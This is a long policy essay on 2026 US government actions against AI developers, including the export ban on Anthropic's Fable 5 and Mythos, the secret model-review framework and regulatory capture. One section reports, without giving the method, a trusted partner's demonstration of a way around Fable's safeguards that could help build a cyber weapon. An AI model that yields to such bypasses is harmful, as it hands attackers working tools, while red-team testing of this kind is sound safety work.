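The Commerce Department usually uses a public list of controlled items to decide which exports need a licence. A rule from the end of the Biden administration covered the weights of advanced models, but Trump's officials rescinded it in May 2025, so no entry applied to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

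The department instead sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Officials don't have to publish the letter or invite comments first. They had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the tool was familiar but nobody had used it so broadly.

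The ban reached people in California because of another rule. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in San Francisco, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. The rule would clearly cover a foreign employee who handles a model's weights.

Customers are a harder case, because they never receive the model. Fable 5 runs on Anthropic's servers, and a customer in Toronto sends it text and gets text back. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls it a considerable stretch to treat that as a release of the model's technology. The department explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release, and it had already classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use American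 technology remotely. Its members evidently doubted that existing law did so.

The department has some possible answers. A foreign laboratory can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method called distillation, so access might eventually give away the capability itself. Rozenshtein suggests another answer, that some of a model's replies might fall under the rules because they cover information needed to develop controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks.

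The Harvard essay finds both answers weak. The deemed-export rule excludes compiled software, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from it, so the mere possibility of copying a model shouldn't count either. The department's letter restricted the two models as a whole, without identifying any dangerous replies. It also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, which does little to explain why Canadians couldn't use Fable 5.

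Rozenshtein considers the legal theory plausible on its face, and more plausible than the Pentagon's label. The Harvard essay calls the theory novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the law protects a model's output as information. The department lifted the controls a week later, leaving the court little time to settle the question. By then, officials had kept Fable 5 off the market for eighteen days on a theory that may have been wrong.

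### The disputed safeguard flaw

The two sides also disagree about the facts. David Sacks, the White House's former chief adviser on AI, said that a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyber weapon. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it reluctantly imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused.

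Anthropic says the flaw was narrow. It says the tester found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about before the launch, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same weakness. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a security researcher who reviewed the findings and agreed with Anthropic. She thought the ban would hurt the people who defend computer networks.

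Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the department published neither its evidence nor the level of danger that would justify a ban. If Sacks is right, the government acted after a company refused to deal with a serious warning. If Anthropic is right, the government should by the same reasoning have taken GPT-5.5 offline too, but it reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models.

### OpenAI's limited launch

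Two weeks after the letter, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that the government had vetted the partners. On 8 July, according to Axios, the administration approved a broad launch.

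Government approval of a model implies that the government could have refused it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, says developers need the government's approval in practice though no law requires it. The article warns that a president could use such a system to let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or to hold back one company's model while approving another from a firm in which his family had invested. It gives no evidence that either has happened, but under secret rules the public might never find out.

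OpenAI could have refused the request, and nobody has identified a law that refusing would have broken. But it had just watched the government remove a competitor's models from sale, and few boards would ignore that. Later reporting suggests GPT-5.6 was not an isolated case. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published in early December, that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, and that the NSA examined unreleased ones more thoroughly than the public knew. VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, likened this to a secret regulatory regime, though he thought the agency was being sensible.

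"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of how the government treats the leading American developers of closed models. But Chinese laboratories release open weights without Washington's approval, and the administration's review excludes open models.

### A seven-page secret

The June order gave officials until 1 August to work out how the voluntary review would operate. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they met the deadline, but that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. However, *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework took a hands-off approach to open models.

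Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents on 7 August and then sued for them. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to the AI researcher Gary Marcus in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found in response, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

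Officials can have good reasons to classify parts of such a document. Publishing the hacking tests that a model must fail would help anyone who wanted to train a model around them. But the secrecy extends much further than the tests. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress asks about more basic matters, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share them with other governments. Without answers, a developer that gets a refusal can't show that a competitor received easier treatment.

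Leaving out open models is also odd if the purpose is safety, since those are the releases that officials can't reverse later.

### The NSA's request about cryptography

The government had less success when it tried to influence research. In the second half of the year, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that the administration asked the companies to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted any remaining research confined to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

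The companies answered on 5 December in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, promptly told the government and restricted access to the findings. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat, and the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers did not have them. The companies announced no pause. They defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries.

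VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported that the agency was considering tighter restrictions.

This was the best-informed intervention of the year, because the NSA employs some of the world's leading codebreakers and the companies had brought it the problem themselves. It was also among the least coercive, and the companies felt able to disagree in public. The law may partly explain why. Export controls apply when technology reaches a foreigner, so they don't cover an experiment that American staff run on their own company's computers. The government therefore has strong powers over who may use a finished model, but weaker ones over what a laboratory tries to discover.

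### The view from Europe and Canada

In June, neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor the EU's AI Office had the power to do what the Commerce Department did to Fable 5. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days because of the American ban. The ban covered every foreign national, so it also applied to British testers, whatever their institute had agreed with Anthropic.

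Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reported that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, took the ban as a warning against relying on a single supplier. A Toronto hospital that uses an American model is now exposed to decisions by both the company that runs the model and the US government, which can order the company to cut the hospital off. Canadians have no vote over either, and even a large team of Canadian testers couldn't protect the hospital from those decisions.

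Developers in Europe at least know in advance who can order what, because the AI Act lists the AI Office's powers. But the Office has been able to use them for only four months, so nobody can say how closely it would follow the law in an emergency, or how quickly the EU's courts would correct it if it didn't.

### Missing rules or a grudge

Critics of the administration can attribute all this to Trump officials' dislike of one company, while critics of weak oversight can argue that any president with the same vague powers would have done much the same. The four main interventions differ enough to test both explanations.

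| Intervention | Legal basis | Published standard for AI models | Companies affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain label, March | Two procurement statutes; courts split | None | Anthropic |
| Export controls, June | Export law, on a disputed reading | None | Anthropic |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, June | None cited, a request | None | OpenAI |
| Pause in cryptography research, late 2026 | None cited, a request | None | Anthropic, OpenAI, to a lesser extent Google |

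A grudge best explains the Pentagon's supply-chain label for Anthropic. A federal judge examined the officials' motives and found that they were retaliating, and the dispute was about the military's use of Claude, not any danger to the public. But the label did not reflect all of the Pentagon's needs. Chatham House notes reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, use Mythos against foreign adversaries.

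The grudge can't explain GPT-5.6 or the cryptography request, because OpenAI was on good terms with the administration. Officials still told the company when it could sell its product, under an unpublished standard. That part of the pattern comes from the lack of rules.

The motive for the export ban is harder to determine. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it is difficult to know whether safety concerns or hostility to Anthropic led to it. Hegseth celebrated the ban as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company, which suggests hostility. But OpenAI had shown officials its model and accepted their request before launching, while Anthropic, if Sacks is right, rejected a request about a model that was already on sale. An administration with no grudge might also have treated the two companies differently.

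Ball's forecast fits these events better than Cowen's. Officials reacted most strongly to models that could work as weapons, as Ball expected. Cowen thought officials would seize control abruptly because they felt they had none, but by 12 June the White House had already influenced who could use Mythos, and Trump had signed an order for voluntary reviews. The government also did not take over "the whole thing", and within three weeks it gave up most of the control it had seized.

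Cowen's model does fit one feature of the events in June. When Anthropic and the administration disagreed about the flaw, officials had very few options between asking the company to act voluntarily and banning the model. They had no authority to order an independent test, set a deadline for a repair, or restrict one dangerous function while the rest stayed on sale. Officials who can only impose a ban may well do so too early.

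### Whether a staffed agency would have done better

If Congress had created an agency in 2025 with testers, published thresholds and the power to restrict models, the agency could have tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 for the reported flaw within days and compared the results. If GPT-5.5 had failed in the same way, there would have been no case for singling out Anthropic. If Fable 5 had done much worse, allies and customers would have had a reason for the ban. The Commerce Department published no such comparison, although CAISI is part of the department and both companies had given the office early access to their models since 2024.

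Besides lacking testers, the government had no rule that made officials wait for a test or give reasons afterwards. Without such a rule, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have ignored even an excellent finding from a bigger CAISI.

A statute could also have been more dangerous. It would have had to give officials clear authority to block a model, which the Commerce Department probably lacked in June. The head of the oversight agency would have served the same president, and CAISI's directors have come and gone quickly this year. Courts would probably have deferred to the agency, as the appeals court did in the supply-chain label case when it gave the Pentagon extra deference on national security assessments. With a firm legal basis, officials could have kept Fable 5 offline for eighteen weeks.

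Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. That economic pressure would limit the government even under a clearer statute.

Courts might also hold a licensing statute to stricter requirements than an export letter. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a body that licenses speech must decide promptly, carry the burden of proof and submit to quick review by a judge. Whether a model or its output counts as speech is an open question, but a careful Congress would include those safeguards anyway.

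A well-drafted statute would probably have improved the handling of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but it would have done nothing about the supply-chain label. Its value would have depended heavily on whether it replaced the older powers for this purpose. If Congress had added a careful procedure but left export letters available, officials in a hurry would still have used them.

### What the critics asked for

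To address this problem, the Center for American Progress wants Congress to hold hearings and then pass a law with clear requirements for frontier models, including a temporary power for the president to restrict one. Officials who restricted a model would have to disclose the restriction, the company could go to court, and Congress might be able to overrule them. These conditions would apply whatever legal authority the officials used, and would protect open models too. Conner's article grants that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos, so it objects to the lack of limits, not the power itself.

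The demand for a law also came from people who usually oppose regulation. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?*, in the newsletter of Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, considers the export ban worse than licensing models the way the Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines, which it had earlier warned against. The essay says that Congress must act, and calls for clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control, so that the military does not end up running AI policy. A reader commented that drug companies at least get a slow, predictable route to approval, while Anthropic faced a recall without having such a route.

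R Street made many of the same criticisms but did not ask Congress for a statute. It warned that once officials have used an export order this way, any later administration can do the same to any company that becomes inconvenient. It asked for frameworks durable and predictable enough for other countries to rely on.

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argued that Trump created the framework for a workable system in the June order but failed to make it mandatory. Rozenshtein asked Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off.

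The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank in Florida, doubted that a new law was needed. It argued that developers could show CAISI their most novel models a few weeks before release, and the government could respond through existing channels. The institute feared that a regulatory choke point would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. But the government's older powers already give it a choke point, and voluntary cooperation doesn't protect a company from them. Anthropic had been sharing models with CAISI for two years when the export letter arrived.

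Chilson's newsletter suggested that the ban might even help Anthropic. Amodei had called only days earlier for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and a formal licensing system would look moderate next to the power officials had improvised so badly. Sacks had long accused the company of frightening the public to get rules that would burden its smaller competitors.

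## Regulatory capture and the joint power of companies and government

Government officials and companies can gain or lose power together, though people on both sides of the oversight debate often argue as though the two were dividing a fixed amount. If a law lets only firms with a permit sell a product, the officials who issue the permits and the firms that hold them both become more powerful, while customers and shut-out competitors lose. A court that stops an official from favouring a company weakens both the official and the company. When Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that smaller rivals can't meet, he is accusing it of seeking power jointly with the government, and the theory behind the accusation is more than fifty years old.

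### How an industry acquires its regulator

The economist George Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Only the state may lawfully coerce people, and an industry can ask it to use that power to provide cash, keep out new competitors, limit rival products, or fix prices.

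Established firms usually prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of the subsidies. American oil refiners had quotas on imported oil, which cost the public at least $5 billion a year. Stigler estimated that the quotas were worth as much to the refiners as $2.5 billion in cash.

Democracy did not prevent this, even though far more people buy petrol than refine it, because each buyer lost too little to fight the quotas. The $5 billion came to about $25 each for some 200 million Americans, and anyone who studied the quotas and campaigned against them would have given up time worth more than that. The refiners had billions at stake and could afford lobbyists. A politician who refused them would face a well-funded opponent and win few votes from drivers. The politician also could not build a majority from everybody who resented some subsidy, because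 a voter who disliked oil quotas might depend on farm payments.

Stigler's examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since Congress created it in 1938. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, to 7,000 pounds of cargo, while trucks that served only one station could carry 14,000.

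New York's taxis show the mechanism over a longer period. In 1937 the city stopped issuing new taxi licences (medallions), and it kept the number at about 11,800 for half a century. Each passenger only waited a little longer and paid a little more, but by 2013 a medallion sold for more than $1 million. A writer for the newsletter mtslive compares the result to "a kind of heritable peerage". Uber eventually got around the limit by putting cars on the road without medallions. Medallion prices then collapsed, which ruined many drivers who had borrowed to buy one.

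Stigler overstated his case. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, and his evidence fell well short of showing that capture is the norm. He found that states with long railway hauls allowed heavier trucks and attributed this to the railways' interests, but those states may have had fewer people to endanger. Within a decade of his article, Congress had begun deregulating airlines and trucking, and it later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board. Industries also fought many of the environmental and consumer rules of the 1970s and lost. For AI, the most important criticism is that Stigler assumed an industry's interest and the public's must conflict, when a rule can make a company richer and everyone else safer.

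### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that he also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that was hurting start-ups.

The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker later thanked an Anthropic employee for the correction, but said that many serious people in Silicon Valley had found the story believable. His objection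 doesn't depend on whether Amodei said it, because he thinks Anthropic considers AI too dangerous to distribute, while he considers it "too dangerous to centralize".

In *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, explains how centralization would come about. Anthropic can pay for independent tests and a compliance department that a ten-person start-up can't afford. Limits on open models would then push their users towards paid services such as Anthropic's. Miller compares this to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones.

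Amodei replied on X that the choice between handing AI to a few chosen companies and spreading it widely is false. He thinks his critics underrate how far "objective and fair institutional processes" can decentralize power. He offers a crude analogy with the courts, which can feel stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice. He also says Anthropic designs its proposals to slow frontier companies and spare smaller ones, with lighter tests for models behind the frontier. He thinks AI concentrates power for technical reasons whether or not anyone regulates it, and that open weights help somewhat but shift power towards whoever owns the most chips.

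The analogy with courts works only if the AI process has the features that make courts fair. Judges hear both parties, publish their reasons, and cannot be dismissed by either party. The American government's secret framework for reviewing models has none of these features. Amodei makes a good argument for a fair process, but Stigler's work on regulation gives reason to doubt that it would stay fair once only lobbyists were still paying attention.

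### Who lobbied and who would pay

If established AI companies were acquiring regulation in the way Stigler described, most of them should have supported it. This can be checked against their positions on several laws and proposals.

| Measure | Support from companies | Opposition from companies and trade groups |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | xAI; Anthropic, with reservations | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
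| SB 53, California, 2025 | Anthropic; Meta welcomed the signed law | Consumer Technology Association, Chamber for Progress |
| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Anthropic |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | None prominent | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Aleph Alpha |

SB 1047 would have required safety plans and reviews for the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. Opponents called it a plot by the big companies. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* describes the blogger Scott Alexander's enjoyment when three of those companies came out against it. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that regulation was essential, but OpenAI opposed the California bill about fifteen months later. The record of lobbying on the federal ban and in Europe shows the same pattern, though it comes mainly from *AI companies policy advocacy Sep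 2025* (2025), a list whose compiler is openly hostile to several of the companies.

That is strong evidence that the industry as a whole does not want to be regulated. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, since one company can gain from a rule that most of its competitors oppose. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and whether a rule does it depends on who would pay.

SB 53 places little burden on the leading developers. According to a press release on the California State Senate site, the bill wrote into law voluntary safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. A cynic can fairly say that Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, was supporting a requirement to do what it already did. Anthropic said it supported SB 53 partly because the bill relied on disclosure and avoided the technical mandates of SB 1047.

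But the law spares start-ups too. It covers only developers that train models with enormous amounts of computing power, and the full duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei slightly overstates this when he says the law completely exempts smaller companies. According to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*, a news report on the final amendments, frontier developers below the revenue threshold still have to disclose high-level safety details. Miller's ten-person start-up would not have to file anything unless it trained a frontier model.

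Among the companies a rule covers, compliance costs weigh most on those just above its revenue threshold, which is $500 million in SB 53. Kahn reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in August, 130 times that threshold. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 2% of it, and Anthropic would spend about 0.015%. SB 53 probably costs much less than that. A future law requiring months of outside testing could cost far more, and a fixed dollar threshold would then burden a challenger just as it began to threaten the leaders. A threshold that moved with the frontier would avoid this.

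Of Amodei's proposals, the one that could help Anthropic most is for officials to test open models as they approach the frontier. If passing required a model's safeguards to withstand attack, a closed model might pass, but an open model could fail however careful its developer was, because users can strip its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he denies wanting to ban open models or to protect his company from competition. One of the narrower measures he prefers, tighter controls on advanced chips going to authoritarian governments, would still hold back the Chinese companies that make the best open models. The security case for that measure may be sound, but it would also benefit Anthropic, and Amodei's posts aren't enough to establish which reason matters more.

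Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he has his own interest in start-ups facing few rules. Kahn thinks he presents a false choice. San Francisco regulates its sandwich shops, and large chains find the rules easier to meet than small shops do, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison favors Kahn's argument, though, because opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars' worth of chips. In an industry with half a dozen serious competitors, losing one to compliance costs would matter much more.

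### Regulators that depend on the firms

An agency with few experts has to ask the companies it regulates how their products work, what can go wrong and how to test for it. Because the companies know far more than anyone else, their tests become the official ones. If officials later suspect that a test misses something, they have to get the evidence from the developer. The agency can therefore come to see the industry as the industry sees itself, even without bribes or threats.

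The US Federal Aviation Administration is large and expert, but it let Boeing's employees certify much of the 737 MAX. Boeing didn't clearly explain to the agency how far its new flight-control software could push the nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Even a well-staffed agency can therefore depend on a company for critical safety information.

AI offices are much weaker. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the American and British safety institutes developed many of their testing standards with companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic, and that government had agreed to regulate "in lockstep with" industry expertise. Its examples are research and testing partnerships, which show that companies took part in the work but not that any company softened a finding. The American institute, now called CAISI, could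 hardly have built its tests alone on its budget.

Companies can also keep government weak on purpose. In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, MacCleery (2026) thinks decades of industry power have worn down the government's ability to regulate, and she rejects the usual explanation that AI is too hard for legislators to understand. Her clearest case is Colorado, where legislators removed a duty of care, a ban on algorithmic discrimination and a requirement for impact assessments from the state's AI law after more than 150 industry lobbyists had apparently worked on it. She sees the same influence in the March framework in which the White House told Congress not to create a new AI regulator and to rely on "industry-led standards".

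MacCleery is a campaigner, and she doesn't prove that lobbying explains the weakness of federal AI oversight in general. CAISI's lack of funding is especially hard to blame on developers, since several of them give it models voluntarily and Anthropic has asked for more government testing. The Colorado case is still a problem for libertarians who cite Stigler, because his theory is about what industries get from the state, and in Colorado the industry got a weaker law. Capture can also take the form of leaving the government without expertise.

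Publicly funded testers would also weaken Miller's argument about cost, because independent testing shuts out small firms only if they have to pay for it. If CAISI tested a start-up's model for free, as it already tests the models that large developers hand over, the start-up would mostly lose time. IFP estimates that a fully equipped center would cost $84 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of training frontier models.

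### Contracts, land and staff

Companies and government can grow closer without any regulation. AI developers need customers, electricity and places to build, and government can provide all three. An article on the AI Now Institute's website describes exclusive deals for procurement and land that keep power among a few firms. It argues that companies whose leaders profess libertarian ideals could not grow in AI without government support.

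In January 2025 Trump declared a national energy emergency, which he said he would use to approve power plants for AI. Higgs worried about presidents using emergency powers against private business, but Trump offered to use them to help it. In July 2025 the Energy Department picked four of its own sites for AI data centres and power plants. Such help may be good policy, since the country needs electricity. But officials who choose which companies get a site or a contract can reward friends, and a company that has spent billions building on federal land has good reason to stay on good terms with them.

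People also move between the companies and government. Sacks went from venture capital to the White House, and Michael Kratsios left Scale AI, which builds tests for CAISI, to become Trump's science adviser. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned the technology chiefs of Meta and Palantir, along with OpenAI's head of product, as part-time lieutenant colonels. The army gets expertise it could not hire, and the companies' executives learn from the inside how their customer works.

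### The 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), these groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, about what Anthropic alone was earning every eleven hours in August.

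The money came from opposing camps. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions more to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Meta funded its own super PACs, which concentrated on Texas and California.

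The camps fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Together they spent at least $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, by Sledge's count, or 42% of their spending on all the primaries. Leading the Future attacked him, and Public First spent roughly twice as much defending him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the opponents of regulation defeated Bores but did not elect an ally.

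The AI industry's political spending had worse results in the autumn. Leading the Future's allied groups spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

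The number of races the super PACs won can overstate or understate their influence. They often backed candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes cryptocurrency groups doing this to reward loyal politicians and make their record look impressive. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. So although CNBC counted 25 primary winners among Leading the Future's first 28 candidates, that doesn't show the money changed votes. But members of Congress in safe seats also write laws, and money spent supporting them may buy a hearing later.

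Stigler's theory helps explain the losses. It assumes that costs are spread so thinly that voters ignore them. But a data centre brings noise and fears of higher electricity bills to its neighbours, who can organise, and by November many of them had. The lobbying in Colorado drew much less public attention and apparently achieved much more.

### Whether "fusion" says more than "influence"

In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* (2025), the political scientist Ian Bremmer argued that state and technological power were fusing into a "hybrid Leviathan" that served a narrow elite. His main example was Elon Musk, who spent nearly $300 million helping Trump win in 2024 and then received sweeping authority over federal agencies while still running his companies. Bremmer contrasted this with China, where the state directs technology companies, but thought the two systems were converging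 on control without consent.

A company has influence when it persuades officials who could have decided otherwise. Company and government would be fused if each depended on the other too much to refuse it, or if the same people were on both sides. Friedman's hope that economic power will offset political power depends on the two staying separate. If the company that holds your records also helps the government analyse them, you can no longer turn to one for protection from the other.

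By that test, Musk's position in early 2025 did amount to fusion, but it lasted only about four months. He left the government at the end of May, and within days he and Trump were insulting each other in public while Trump threatened Musk's contracts. Bremmer's other well-known example is a case of private power that even the Pentagon couldn't override. In 2022, Musk refused to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack. Bremmer also suggests that Musk's AI company might be training models on federal data, but this is speculation, which he acknowledges by writing "for all we know."

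The events of 2026 look more like hard bargaining than a fusion of company and government power, because fused partners would have had nothing to fight about. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court while its engineers reportedly helped the NSA, and OpenAI gave way over GPT-5.6 but not over cryptography research.

"Fusion" is therefore too strong a word for relations between Washington and the AI industry as a whole, but it fits some arrangements, especially in defence and surveillance, where a few firms sell to one customer and secrecy keeps outsiders away. A testing office in the Commerce Department has little to do with those contracts, so refusing to fund it wouldn't weaken the ties between those firms and the government.

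### When capacity makes capture more likely

The risk of capture grows with an agency's power to keep firms out of the market. An office that only tests models doesn't issue permits, so companies gain less by controlling it. They might still want it to report flattering results or withhold bad ones, and outsiders can't check for either because CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations.

Developers would gain much more by capturing a licensing agency. The agency would be most vulnerable if it charged every applicant the same fee, copied its standards from the leading firms' existing practices and hired officials who expected to work for those firms next. A long ban on officials moving to a developer would reduce the temptation to favour future employers, but it would also deter the researchers the agency most needed. Publishing test results would do less harm to recruitment and would let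 staff at rival companies and universities spot favouritism.

Washington's informal approval system is already vulnerable to capture. A company that wanted a rival's model delayed would need to persuade only a few officials, and the public would have no record of the conversation. If Congress replaced that system with published rules, it would probably reduce the risk of capture but increase the government's formal authority. If it added a licensing agency and left the informal system in place, lobbyists could try to influence both.

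The number of overseers also affects how easily companies can capture them. Belshaw's *The concentration of power in AI labs* reproduces an argument that developers facing many institutions "must satisfy many masters rather than capturing one regulator". Colorado's experience suggests a limit to this protection, since an industry that can spare 150 lobbyists can lobby many institutions at once.

Stigler thought preaching at regulators was useless. He argued that reformers had to change a commission's political support and stop rewarding commissioners for serving the industry. Voters angry about data centres have changed the politics of AI for now. Two years from now, developers' lawyers will follow the drafting of a testing standard but most of those voters won't, so a regulator would need its own chemists and security researchers to review the draft.

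## Which concentration of power is worse

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticized colleagues who showed that a real market fell short of an ideal one and concluded that government should step in, without asking how a real government would perform. He called this the "nirvana approach" and recommended comparing real institutions with one another. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes his names for the three fallacies behind it: the grass is greener (assuming the untried alternative must be better), the free lunch (assuming the remedy will cost nothing), and people could be different (assuming a new institution will change human nature).

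People on both sides of the AI debate make these mistakes. Some compare Mark Zuckerberg with an imaginary agency of disinterested scientists. Others compare the Commerce Department with an imaginary market in which every hospital can choose among dozens of suppliers. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, argues that Demsetz himself took the nirvana approach in a well-known article on why societies adopt private property, published two years before his critique of that approach.

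Real governments also differ in how well elections and courts constrain them. Danish ministers lose elections and obey the courts, while the ruling parties of Turkey and, after 2010, Hungary weakened their countries' courts. The strength of American democracy matters most for AI because most frontier developers are American companies.

### Force and the ability to leave

Unlike a developer, a government can send armed police to someone's home, which is why Hayek feared a junior official more than a millionaire. The Commerce Department's letter shut down two Anthropic models in June, and Anthropic had no comparable power over the department.

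Governments are a greater danger than private developers in the use of force. A model that breaks into a hospital's network can hurt people as badly as police violence can, but a developer that used its model this way would be committing a crime, and its staff could go to prison.

Governments are even more dangerous where nobody restrains them, but leaving AI to companies would not help much there. After a failed coup in 2016, the Turkish government dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and put more than 900 companies under the control of a state fund. A government that can do that can also take over an AI developer and its knowledge.

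Companies are easier to leave than governments. A dissatisfied customer can switch chatbots in minutes, but a citizen who wants to leave has to find another country willing to take them, and the United States taxes its citizens even after they move. The difference nearly disappears for people who are neither customers nor citizens, since they can't escape a company's dangerous release or an American export order.

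### Votes and courts

Americans can replace their president every four years, while people who use Meta's products have no vote on who runs the company. This is a real advantage for government, but a small one in practice, because elections are decided on many issues and the official who signs an export letter is not elected.

Courts often constrain companies more than governments. People harmed by a company can sue it for damages, but Americans can sue the federal government for damages only where Congress has allowed it. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave presidents complete immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers and presumed immunity for their other official acts. Chief executives of companies have no comparable immunity. But lawsuits work badly after a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

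Governments can also change the courts. A Hungarian law that took effect in 2012 lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out about a tenth of them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary that November, but by then the government had filled many of the posts. In Turkey, the authorities jailed the mayor of Istanbul in March 2025, on the day his party chose him to run for president. A government that can do such things is only slightly more accountable than a company, but it still commands more force.

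### Competence and incentives

Developers usually understand their models better than officials do, though the NSA's codebreakers and Britain's AI Security Institute are exceptions in their own fields. But that knowledge doesn't qualify an engineer to decide how much risk a hospital should bear for someone else's profit. A legislature has a better claim to make that decision because it depends on whose interests count.

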